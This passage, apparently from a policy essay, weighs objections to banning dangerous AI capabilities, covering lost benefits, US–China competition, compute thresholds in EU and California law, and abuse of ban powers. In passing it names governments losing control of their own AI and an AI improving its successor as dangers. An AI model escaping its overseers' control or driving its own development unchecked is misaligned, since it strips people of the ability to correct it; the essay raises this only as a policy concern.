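The Trump administration's main objection is that bans would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This is a serious objection to a ban on AI that improves AI, since the same methods might produce better medicine sooner. It has little force against a ban on unauthorised copying or on helping beginners make a biological weapon, because honest users would lose almost nothing. The administration's order in June also shows that it will restrict a model when it thinks the danger is great enough.

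Another objection is that a ban would hold back only the countries that obey it. If the United States stopped a line of research and China did not, China might still build the dangerous system, with less outside scrutiny. This argument is strongest for abilities that bring a military or economic advantage, such as hacking and speeding up research. Neither government gains much from AI that helps strangers make biological weapons or from losing control of its own AI. The arms-control precedents suggest that states keep bans more readily when they give up little, so negotiators would do better to start with those two dangers.

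Critics can also object that nobody knows how to set the thresholds, but that uncertainty doesn't justify having none. A speed limit of 50 is somewhat arbitrary too, and it still makes drivers safer. For frontier AI, Jackson and colleagues find no agreement even on the best current method of modelling these risks. Lawmakers have used the amount of computing in a model's training as a substitute. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26. These figures are good enough for triggering duties such as risk assessment. They would be a poor basis for a ban, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a large model may be harmless. A cautious threshold that regulators revise as tests improve would still sometimes block a harmless model, which is acceptable for the biological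 risks but much less so for hacking skills that defenders need.

A government could abuse the power to ban models by punishing a company it dislikes. An established company could also use that power against a competitor, and people might suspect this whenever one AI company reports a flaw in another's model. The June episode supports the fear of abuse, but it happened without any law on dangerous capabilities. A statute that required published criteria, independent tests and a quick appeal would make abuse harder than it is now, though a government could still appoint compliant testers.

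The mapping study sets out the writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries outside the United States and China, which have no frontier developer, can't constrain the companies that build these models and should concentrate on how people use them. He is largely right about research inside the companies, because a law passed in Brasília or Brussels can't slow down an AI that is improving its successor in San Francisco. But these countries can still refuse to let a dangerous model onto their market, and the study argues that they can close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty. A parliament could begin by deciding who should look for breaches of the bans it has already passed.
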